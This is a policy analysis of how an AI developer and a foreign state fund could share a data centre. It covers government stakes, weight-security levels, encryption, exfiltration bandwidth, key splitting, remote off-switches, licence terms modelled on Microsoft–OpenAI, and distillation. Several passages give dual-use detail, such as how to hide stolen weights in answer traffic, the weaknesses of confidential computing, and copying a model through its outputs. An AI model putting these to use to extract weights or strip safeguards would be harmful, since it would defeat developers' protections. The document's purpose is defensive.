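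The American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting subsidies into shares. The stake is passive, so it gives the government a share of any gains but no role in running the company. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the government also agreed to take shares in nine quantum computing companies in exchange for about $2 billion in grants.

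In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made a similar offer, proposing to give the US government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, and American households might receive dividends. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. These reports don't mention a board seat or a veto.

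The fund might also take stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta. A few hours after the report, an unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a government stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic declined to comment. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking far more, through a one-time tax of 50% of large AI companies' stock. If those shares carried ordinary votes, they could bring the government close to outright control.

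A home state can control a developer without owning shares. The US government owned no part of Anthropic when its June order led the company to switch off its two best models. A 5% stake in a developer would add little to that power, but it could affect how officials use it. If the government held 5% of OpenAI, for example, and a safety order cut the company's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose $4.26 billion.

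### When possession decides

Shares and votes decide a dispute when one state's courts can enforce orders against the company, its managers and its property. The Enterprise Chamber could take away Wingtech's votes within days because Nexperia is a Dutch company, but it could not make a plant manager in Dongguan hand over a seal. Ownership percentages also matter when a law attaches consequences to them, as with the 20% limit for ByteDance.

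When the site and its staff are in another country, whoever holds the site can defy a majority of shares or board seats for as long as the local authorities tolerate it. How useful the site remains depends on what they still need from outside. Wu needed Arm's designs, and Arm kept licensing them. The Chinese half of Nexperia needed wafers and found other suppliers within a year.

The developer in the example venture can prepare for such a dispute by having its own appointee registered as the legal representative, requiring two signatures for large payments, and paying its key staff directly. It could also refuse to send new models to a manager whom the board has dismissed. These steps might save its investment, because customers will eventually want a better model, but they do much less to protect the model already at the site. Although the developer's three directors can dismiss a disloyal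 manager at any time, a manager with access to the weights may already have copied them.

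## Can model weights be kept safe on a partner's soil?

A developer can make such copying much harder, even in a building it does not control, but how much harder depends on who is trying. In the example venture, the fund's government may own the power station, license the guards and employ some of the technicians. As the host state, it can give orders to people whom a foreign thief would have to get past.

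If the weights are stolen, the developer could lose its investment. Anyone with the weights can also remove most of a model's safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025), so a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks would no longer refuse. This is one reason home states care about theft from private companies.

### Five levels of protection

The usual standard for judging the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

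| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that could be at the example venture's site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A teenager trying stolen passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | A criminal who scans many companies for weak points |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A technician bribed by a rival company |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | An intelligence service that wants the model among many other things |
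| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | The same service, if the model is its main target |

The gap between the lower levels and SL5 is very wide. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of publicly known techniques and spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

According to Belfield, no company met SL3 in September 2024. In a talk the following May, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists from developers, data-centre companies and government, but stressed that the estimate was her own because developers did not publish their levels.

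AI developers' statements in 2026 are more about the security levels they are aiming for than the levels they have reached. Google DeepMind's April framework sets a "Security Level 2+" for models that could be badly misused, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic's February policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

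Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of October 2026 gives no RAND level for the company's own systems. The company aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but it does not guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. In May it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of such networks and planned to run some models on them soon. It also added physical security at data centres to its goals because it is now building more of its own.

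OpenAI tightened its security in August, after it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised stronger encryption and protection of weights. OpenAI later required its strictest safeguards for all work on Astra, and many jobs stayed paused because they did not yet meet those safeguards.

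On this evidence, most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in 2025, and none of these 2026 statements claims a higher level. Protection against states still seems to be mostly planned. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A small host state that owns the building doesn't need one of the world's best intelligence services to get at the weights.

### Encryption and the remote check

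The simplest defence is to encrypt the weights file wherever the venture stores it and keep the key in the developer's home state. Someone who steals a disk then gets only unreadable data. But the model cannot normally run on encrypted weights, so the chips have to decrypt them to answer a customer's question. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but they need heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, according to Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

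Confidential computing is meant to confine decrypted weights to protected hardware. It keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote party which software is running. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into every AI chip. At startup, the chip computes a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single line. It signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody at the site can read, then sends the fingerprint and signature to the developer.

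The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it has approved. It releases the key to the weights only if both checks pass, and encrypts the key so that only that chip can open it. The chip blocks the rest of the server from accessing its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Because a frontier model runs on many chips at once, the chip encrypts its traffic with neighbouring chips as well as everything else it sends out.

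If one of the fund's engineers had an administrator's password for the servers, he would see only encrypted data. If he installed a program to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the developer would withhold the key.

The developer can use the check to verify which software is running, but not who has physical access to the machine. Researchers with physical access have defeated current confidential-computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks a product should withstand, exclude physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building, but in the example venture the building's owner could be the attacker.

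The software protection has weaknesses too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the AI chip. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor, but such features take years to reach the market. A developer equipping a 500-megawatt site today has to accept the protections of current chips.

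### People, walls and alarms

The developer therefore also has to control who can reach the machines. Under the draft SL5 standard, only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any important operation on the weights, so a bribed technician would have to persuade a colleague to join him.

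The two-person rule is much weaker against a government, because one order can compel both people if they are citizens of the host state. The venture could require one person from each side, but the developer would then need its own staff on site day and night, and the host could refuse them visas. The fund's fifty engineers would also need escorts whenever they entered, making it harder for them to learn by working alongside the developer's staff.

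Vetting people is also difficult. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can check its employees well enough for SL5, and suggest that it may need a government's help. In the example venture, the host government knows the most about the local technicians, but it is also the government that the security measures are supposed to keep out. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) lists hostile states and sophisticated insiders as separate threats to the largest data centres, but a technician at this site could be an insider working for a hostile state.

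The draft standard borrows its building rules from American facilities for secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, windowless shell, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and separate equipment smooths the power supply, because changes in the current can reveal what a machine is doing. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its secrets. If the host state itself is behind a break-in, the responders may be under its command.

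Seals and sensors on the racks let the developer detect when someone has opened one. The developer can't recover a stolen copy, but it can stop sending new models to the site. In a better enclosure, the chip erases its keys when sensors detect tampering, so the developer doesn't need a local court or guard to act in time. A clumsy repair might trigger this by accident, but it would only cause an interruption, because the developer could check the machine and send the keys again.

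OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Stargate UAE data centre, so US companies should decide who logs in. The two governments promised identity checks, which keep out unwelcome customers but don't stop the site's owner from opening a server rack. This is already a practical problem, because OpenAI's local inference service runs on chips in the UAE.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Another defence is to make the data line too slow to carry the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that caps the outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them, whatever software those machines are running. The shortest time in which a thief could send out the file is then easy to calculate:

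*days needed = size of the weights file ÷ outgoing data allowed per day*

The example venture's file is one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes.

| Outgoing line | Gigabytes per day | Shortest time for the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gigabits per second, no cap | 108,000 | 13 minutes |
| Serving customers | 200 | 5 days |
| Serving customers, with hidden reasoning removed | 50 | 20 days |
| Training, with only short reports leaving | 1 | 1,000 days |

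The cap works well for training because a training run takes in a lot of data but needs to send out very little. Stealing the model would take 1,000 days, and by then it would be nearly three years old. A site that serves customers cannot have such a low cap, since its answers are outgoing traffic. AI models write in tokens, fragments of words that take up about four bytes each, so 200 gigabytes is roughly 50 billion tokens, or 50 million answers of 1,000 tokens. If the site must send that much every day, the cap can't go below 200 gigabytes a day, and a thief could copy the model out in five days.

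Five days is the worst case, and it would require the thief to fill the whole line with weights. Customers would then get no answers, and somebody would soon notice. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic could send two gigabytes a day and would need 500 days. Safety at a site that serves customers therefore depends on noticing unusual traffic, while at a training site the cap protects the weights even if nobody is watching. All these times would halve if the thief accepted a less accurate copy with every number rounded to half its length.

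Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a developer can reduce the traffic that has to leave the site by deleting this reasoning there and sending the customer only the answer. If the reasoning made up three quarters of the 200 gigabytes, the limit on outgoing traffic could fall to 50 gigabytes.

The developer can also check that the traffic consists of answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and now attaches digital signatures to all its internal token traffic. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless error so far. If such checks became reliable, they would make it much harder for a thief to disguise pieces of the weights file as ordinary answers, but they would not stop a customer from training an imitation model on genuine answers.

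A cap on outbound data limits only the connection it is applied to. Someone could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive, and whoever controls the building could lay a second cable. Caps therefore work best against hackers who break in over the network and need to get the weights out the same way. Against the host state, caps are only as effective as the security of the building and the chips.

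### Where to train, run and store

For the security of the weights alone, these numbers favour training abroad over serving customers there, but a cap offers almost no protection for the developer's methods. At one gigabyte a day, a ten-kilobyte file of code gets out in less than a second, and the most valuable part of a training recipe may be even shorter. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some methods.

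Their report, also for RAND, extends the five levels to methods and lists 44 ways to attack those methods. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and conversation. A venture that had promised to teach the partner's engineers would struggle to follow such rules. The case for training at home therefore depends more on the need to protect methods than on the need to protect weights.

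A cap also restricts the developer, which would need 1,000 days to send the weights of a model trained at the capped site home over the line. Thiergart and colleagues propose that it carry the weights out on encrypted disks instead. Their standard requires machines with direct access to the weights to be in one building and bars them from connecting by network to similar machines elsewhere, so one training run could hardly span several sites. They speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day.

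This conflicts with the plan to spread the UAE campus over many sites to protect it from missiles. It would also be a problem for Forethought's allied project, which has half its computers in the United States and half elsewhere. Each training run would probably have to happen in one member's territory, and that member would have the best opportunity to take the model.

SL5 as drafted would rule out the example venture's business. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, and the draft was designed mainly for developers that use their best models internally to automate AI research. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could still run models for customers under SL5. A model that serves a country's hospitals and ministries will have to run with less protection than SL5 requires.

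Storage is the easiest of the three activities to place abroad. The host can keep an encrypted copy of the weights without having the key, and no data needs to leave the site until the developer wants its copy back. The arrangement resembles Estonia's databases in Luxembourg. The backup would protect the developer against losing a site at home, but the host would get little in return for its land and electricity.

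Running models at the partner's site makes most sense for models whose theft the developer could tolerate. These may be smaller models, which caps on outgoing data protect less well. At the example site, a cap of 200 gigabytes a day would let a 100-gigabyte file out in 12 hours. The developer could keep its best model at home and let customers in the host state reach it over the network. The partner's site would then never run the best model, and the partner would probably ask to pay less for its 49%.

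### Six keys out of nine

When a project has several owners, they might not trust any one member to hold the key to the weights. One solution is to require several members to unlock the weights together, which Bluemke and colleagues compare to a deposit box that opens only when several people bring their keys. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement for a project with nine founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

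One way to do this is to split the key, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The simplest version requires two people. Draw a straight line on a graph, and let the secret be the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Give each person one point on the line. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points fix the line and reveal the secret. To require six people, replace the line with a curve that has six unknown numbers:

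*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

Here *s* is the key, and *a₁* to *a₅* are random. The first founder gets the value *f(1)*, the second gets *f(2)*, and so on up to *f(9)*. Any six founders have six equations for six unknowns, so they can work out *s*. With five values, every possible key remains equally likely. (For this to be exactly true, the calculation has to use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime.)

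Any six of the nine founders could open the file, which makes 84 possible groups. If three founders lost their secret values or refused to help, the other six could still go ahead, but any four could block the rest. The United States would need five partners whatever its share of the votes, so it could win the vote and still be unable to open the file. This would partly repair the gap in Forethought's draft treaty.

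But splitting the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once six founders have agreed to run the model, a machine has to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights, and the country hosting that machine could copy both. The weights are also exposed during training, when machines work on them unencrypted for months before there is a finished file to encrypt. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is hard to meet because the founders would need chips that keep the key from the host country, and those chips would again be open to physical attack.

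Another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate together without any of them seeing the whole input. The parties have to exchange many messages, and Bluemke and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for wide use. The method is not a dependable option for a frontier model that has to answer millions of customers quickly.

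The example venture could use the same mathematics. If the developer and the fund each held one of two values needed to start the model, either could prevent it from starting. They could also give a third value to a trustee in another country and require any two of the three. The developer could then run the model with the trustee's help if the fund obstructed it, but the fund and the trustee could also run it without the developer. A developer that wants to keep control would refuse the three-value arrangement unless the trustee's instructions let the trustee help the fund only in a few named emergencies.

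### Off-switches

A developer that controls the key can also turn the model off from abroad. A stop command is not very reliable, because a host state that has seized the site can cut the connection that would carry it. It is safer to make the chips request new permission at regular intervals and erase the key if they don't receive it. Cutting the connection then turns the model off. This method works only as long as the chips resist tampering, and it doesn't affect copies that someone has already taken.

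The developer's ability to shut off the model gives the host state a reason not to depend on it. After Anthropic's shutdown in June, a host has to assume that the developer's government can also use any switch the developer holds. How long each permission lasts determines who bears more of the risk. If the chips need permission every day, a seized site can run the model for at most one more day, but a hospital that relies on the model has no longer than that to find a replacement. If permission lasts 90 days, the hospital has up to three months, but so does anyone in the building trying to extract the weights from a running machine.

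Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to off-switches in the project's data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI is built. But half the computers would be on American soil, where the American government would have the physical advantages of any host state and might disable the switches first.

Nine switches also make the project less reliable if each country can use its own without asking the others. If each founder independently has a 2% chance per year of shutting the project down, by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would prevent most accidents, but the United States would then need to win over fewer partners to avoid being stopped.

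In the example venture, the two sides could agree that the developer may cut off its newest model at once but must keep an older one running for hospitals and emergency services. The older model would run on separate machines, without needing authorization from abroad, so Washington could not switch it off remotely. The developer would have no technical means of stopping it either, and would be wise to choose a model whose weights it could accept losing.

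## Contracts that separate use of a model from the methods behind it

Besides settling which model to place at the site, the parties must agree in the licence what the partner may do with the model, what the partner's engineers may see while they do it, and which permissions the developer can revoke. A contract can grant access in stages.

| What the contract grants | What the partner can do | What it learns | What the developer can withdraw |
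|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Send questions over a network and keep the answers | What the model can do and how to ask for it | All further answers, at once |
| A hosted copy | The same, on machines in its own country that the developer controls | How to run the building, the chips and the service | The model, if the developer still controls the key |
| Rights to adapt | Change the model's behaviour with its own examples, through a tool | How to prepare data and test a changed model | The tool and the underlying model, but not the examples |
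| The weights | Run, study and alter the model anywhere | The model's structure, and how to run it without help | Only the legal permission |
| The methods | Train new models | How the developer works | Only what it has not yet shown |

For the first three steps, the developer can enforce the limits itself by refusing a request or withholding a key. Once the partner holds the weights or knows the methods, the developer has to go to court to enforce them. It may also have to do so for a hosted copy if the partner owns the building where the copy is kept.

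A partner can take the steps out of order. For example, a developer could teach an old training recipe without handing over any weights, and a state with many chips and good researchers might prefer that.

### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

The most instructive public example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied data centres, which is roughly what a host state now offers. The comparison is limited because both companies are American and subject to the same courts and export rules.

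Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its rights broadly, saying it could use OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, in products such as its Copilot assistant, under a contract that ran to 2030.

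In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI separated Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models from its rights to the methods behind them. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, it may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after AGI. Its rights to "research", which the companies define as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, last through 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

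Model weights fall under the longer-lasting rights. The companies exclude model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning (adapting) models from their definition of research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The statement gives no separate end date for these rights, so they presumably run to 2032, as the rights to the models do. But the companies count models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so the longer-lasting rights seem not to cover the weights of a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff, although they do cover the weights of a model it sells.

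The exclusion of weights follows the sentence about internal models and begins "Beyond that". OpenAI's version has a comma after those words, which makes it clear that the internal models are an exception. Microsoft's version has no comma, so a hurried reader could take "that research IP" as a single phrase and miss the exception.

A state that copied this wording could be denied the model it most wanted. Suppose the developer trains a model so useful for AI research that the developer decides not to sell it. The state has paid for access to "models", but this one counts as research, and the developer alone decides whether to release it. The state could ask for a definition under which any model that the developer's staff have used for, say, nine months counts as a product. The developer would resist, because it might be withholding the model for safety reasons.

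If nothing changes, in 2031 Microsoft's engineers will be able to run and adapt the models OpenAI sells, but will have no right to see how OpenAI trains new ones. They will still remember what they read about OpenAI's methods before then, and the published terms do not specify whether they may keep using it.

### The panel, and the changes of 2026

Before the October deal, the contract gave great weight to OpenAI's declaration that it had reached AGI. The deal added the expert panel to check such a declaration. Once verified, it would have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to object. They could dispute whether the definition was met, because someone has to decide what counts as most economically valuable work. The statement does not specify who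 appoints the experts or how they vote.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI the same day, confirming that the exclusive licence, the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. According to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract two months later.

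| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Amendment of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Through 2030 or verified AGI, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
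| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Microsoft's cloud only, for access through an interface | Any cloud, though products normally launch on Microsoft's first |

Microsoft (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the AGI clause through the companies' successive statements, concluded from this phrase that the clause was dead (Willison, 2026). Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion. They are clearly right about the payments, but the phrase applies only to those, and the announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research methods. A verified AGI might still end Microsoft's access to the methods, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract.

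The companies replaced a payment term based on an event they might have disputed with one based on a date and a sum. A venture with a state would do well to start with the same approach. A date can be unfair to one side if technology moves faster than expected, but the parties don't need a panel to determine whether the date has arrived.

Microsoft's licence has also been more stable than its shareholding. Its stake fell from about 27% after the October 2025 deal to 24% at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's stock-market filing. The licence still runs to 2032. Microsoft received $10 billion from its business with OpenAI that quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue. The filing does not separate payments for cloud services from OpenAI's share of revenue, which press reports put at 20%.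 A state fund that expects later investors to dilute its stake should put whatever it needs into the licence.

### Who owns what the venture makes

Lawyers call the intellectual property each party brings to a venture "background" and the intellectual property the venture creates "foreground". In the example venture, the developer's background is the weights, the code and the methods. The fund might bring a collection of court records in the local language. Each side normally keeps its background and lets the venture use it for the agreed purpose.

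Foreground, the intellectual property created during the venture, is harder to divide. If an engineer at the site finds a way to serve the same customers with 10% fewer chips, the developer will want to use the idea in all its data centres, and the fund will want something in return. Joint ownership works badly across borders because the rules differ. In the United States each owner of a patent can normally license it without asking the co-owner, while in Britain an owner needs the co-owner's consent. It is simpler for the venture to own the invention and license it back to the developer. If the developer insists on an exclusive licence, the fund will have paid for research it can't use elsewhere.

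Adapted models raise the question of ownership in its sharpest form, because an altered copy of the weights contains nearly everything in the original. A common technique avoids the problem by leaving the weights alone and storing the changes in a separate file, an adapter. Models keep their weights in large grids of numbers. If *W* is one such grid, the adapted model uses

*W + BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner grids. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, the original has 100 million numbers. If *B* is 10,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 10,000, the change takes only 320,000, or 0.32%. At that ratio, the adapter for a one-terabyte model would be about 3.2 gigabytes.

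The venture can own the adapter outright while the developer owns the model. The adapter is useless without the exact model it was made for, so the developer gives little away and the fund should not pay much for it. The examples used to teach the model local law or medical terms, and the tests of whether it had learned them, remain useful for longer because the venture can use them with another supplier's model. The venture should own both, and the licence back to the developer should exclude customers' data.

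The licence also needs a field of use and a territory. A field of "public services and commerce" would let a hospital use the model but leave it unclear whether the army and the secret police could, so the parties should address both by name. Territory can mean where the machines are, where the customer is registered or where its staff work, and an airline based in the host state might meet only one of these tests in each foreign city.

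### What the partner's engineers may see

The contract needs a schedule that lists the systems the fund's fifty engineers may log into, the rooms they may enter and the subjects the developer will teach them. The developer can give them separate accounts and record what they open. It may also want them to promise not to work on competing projects for a year after they leave, though a court in the host state might not enforce that promise against its own citizens.

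Technology contracts sometimes contain a residuals clause, which lets people use whatever they remember without notes. This could give away a developer's methods, because some of the most valuable can be stated in a sentence. But without such a clause, engineers who have spent five years at the site can't be sure what they may do in their next job. A workable compromise is to list the skills that engineers may use anywhere, such as running a cluster, testing a model and building an adapter, and to keep everything else confidential. Older joint ventures offer better evidence than any contract of how much engineers learn in practice.

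If the partner wants to learn to train models, the developer can promise to hand over its methods for training a model some time after launch, for example three years. The delay protects the developer's lead, but by then the methods may be worth little more than what rivals have published. The parties could instead agree on a shorter delay and limit how the partner uses the methods. The October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI include a similar limit. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declares AGI, it must respect thresholds on computing power, which the companies set well above the largest systems at the time. The developer's home state would want a much lower limit for a foreign fund.

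The developer's home state can restrict the sharing of methods even when no file crosses a border. American export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting the person read a screen or discussing the technology with them can count as a release. The rule doesn't cover permanent US residents or published information.

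Training the fund's engineers at the developer's headquarters can therefore require a licence too. If one of them is a citizen of a third country, the developer may need permission for that country as well. Whether a given training recipe is controlled depends on how officials classify it, and they can change the classification after the parties have signed.

If the US government refuses a licence, the developer will usually have a valid excuse for not teaching, and the fund will have no claim against it. The fund should therefore price the teaching separately, so that it can recover the money for any teaching not delivered. If it paid $500 million for five years of teaching and an order stopped it after two, the fund would get $300 million back.

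### A copy with a trustee, and the right to check

Companies that depend on a supplier's software often ask the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral third party, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. This arrangement, known as escrow, could also cover model weights. It would suit a developer that doesn't want to leave an older model running outside its control at the site.

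The trustee would need the weights file, the code that runs the model, instructions, and a test showing that the package works on the chips the venture owns. The developer would have to replace the deposit whenever it launched a new model, or hospitals might receive a system several years out of date.

A trustee who holds the deposited file in the home state may have to obey an order not to release it, while one in the host state may have to obey an order to release it. A third country is a better location, but sending the weights there may require an export licence. The parties could give the trustee an encrypted file and keep the key elsewhere, so that neither a thief nor a single government gets a usable copy.

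The parties will argue longest about what triggers release of the deposited model. Bankruptcy is easy to agree on, but the host state faces a greater danger from a home-state order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its best models in June 2026. If such an order triggered release, the deposit would defeat the order, so the home state would have little reason to license the deposit. A deposit of the newest model will therefore probably cover only commercial failures, though the home state might accept a wider trigger for an older model.

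Audit rights let each side check the other. The developer will want to inspect access records, count the machines and see whether anyone has used the model outside the agreed field. Ministries won't want the developer reading their documents, so an independent auditor could examine the records and report only breaches. The fund should be able to check that it is getting the model it pays for. Its auditor could put the same thousand test questions to the venture's model and to the version sold in the home state. Clearly lower scores from the venture's model would be good evidence that it is weaker.

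### Copying a model through its answers

Even the lowest level of access lets a determined partner copy part of a model. In distillation, someone collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the term originally referred specifically to training the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to each possible output. An interface usually shows only the text, not these probabilities. But the copier doesn't need to know how the stronger model is built, and standard fine-tuning tools are enough, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out.

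*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small open model with three billion weights improved when trained on worked solutions written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The model scored between 52% and 55% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 3% for a version trained only on questions and final answers. On a harder test the gain was small, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Some of the gain on the first test may come from learning to write out the working, which is missing from the questions and final answers.

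*The Distillation Game* also reports that the small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, though the summaries still helped. Deleting the reasoning before answers leave the site therefore makes distillation harder, as well as slowing theft of the weights. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) reports that the distilled model picked up habits such as trying several approaches and tracking its own progress. These habits made it more flexible on reasoning problems, which may explain why the reasoning is so valuable.

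Contracts have not stopped distillation. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from using its Claude models, and other American developers have similar rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts (Fudan University, 2026). It later accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cites both claims and warns that nobody has independently verified them. If they are right, the largest campaign began two months after the first public accusation.

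In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and described distillation as the core of those companies' development. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared bulk subscriptions among teams. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied this and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

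The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. Their larger claim is also in dispute. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models are useful for starting to teach a model to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped them earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*.

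SCSP's figures are inconclusive. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025 and about 9 behind that November. More companies were allegedly copying by then, so copying did not close the gap, though it may have kept the gap from growing further. A copy is also not always inferior to the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original, but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

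Courts offer developers little help against outsiders who copy their models. Lawyers quoted by Hindustan Times think a developer could sue for breach of its terms, but proof is hard to gather when the copier works through foreign middlemen. A model's answers are also unlikely to count as intellectual property. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, writes that the US government calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. Copiers can also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct copying.

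A joint venture gives the developer a stronger legal position. It knows who its partner is, the partner has signed an explicit ban, and an arbitrator can award damages against the partner's 49% stake. But detecting a breach is much harder. The example site sends out up to 50 million answers a day, more than the 44.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to four Chinese companies combined. At that rate, the fund's engineers could collect as many in about 90 days by keeping 1% of the answers, without creating any false accounts. The developer should assume that its partner can learn to imitate the model's answers, and price the licence accordingly. The training methods are safer, because the answers show the results of training but very little about how it was done.

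### A licence for the example venture

The developer and the fund could agree on the following terms, which assume that the developer operates the site.

1. The venture may run the developer's models at the site and sell their use to civilian customers in the host state. The developer may sell there too, and nobody may use the answers to train a competing model.
2. The developer owns the weights and methods and holds the keys. The venture owns its adapters, examples and tests, and lets the developer use any technical improvement free of charge, without customers' data.
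3. Every model that the developer sells at home reaches the venture within 60 days, if the home state allows it.
4. The developer teaches fifty engineers to run, test and adapt models, and they may use those skills anywhere. It hands over each model's training recipe three years after launch, and refunds the price of any teaching that the home state forbids.
5. A trustee in a third country holds an older model, and releases it for hospitals and emergency services if they have had no service for seven days through no fault of the venture.
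6. An independent auditor checks access records, use of the model and the quality of service every year, and reports breaches to both owners.

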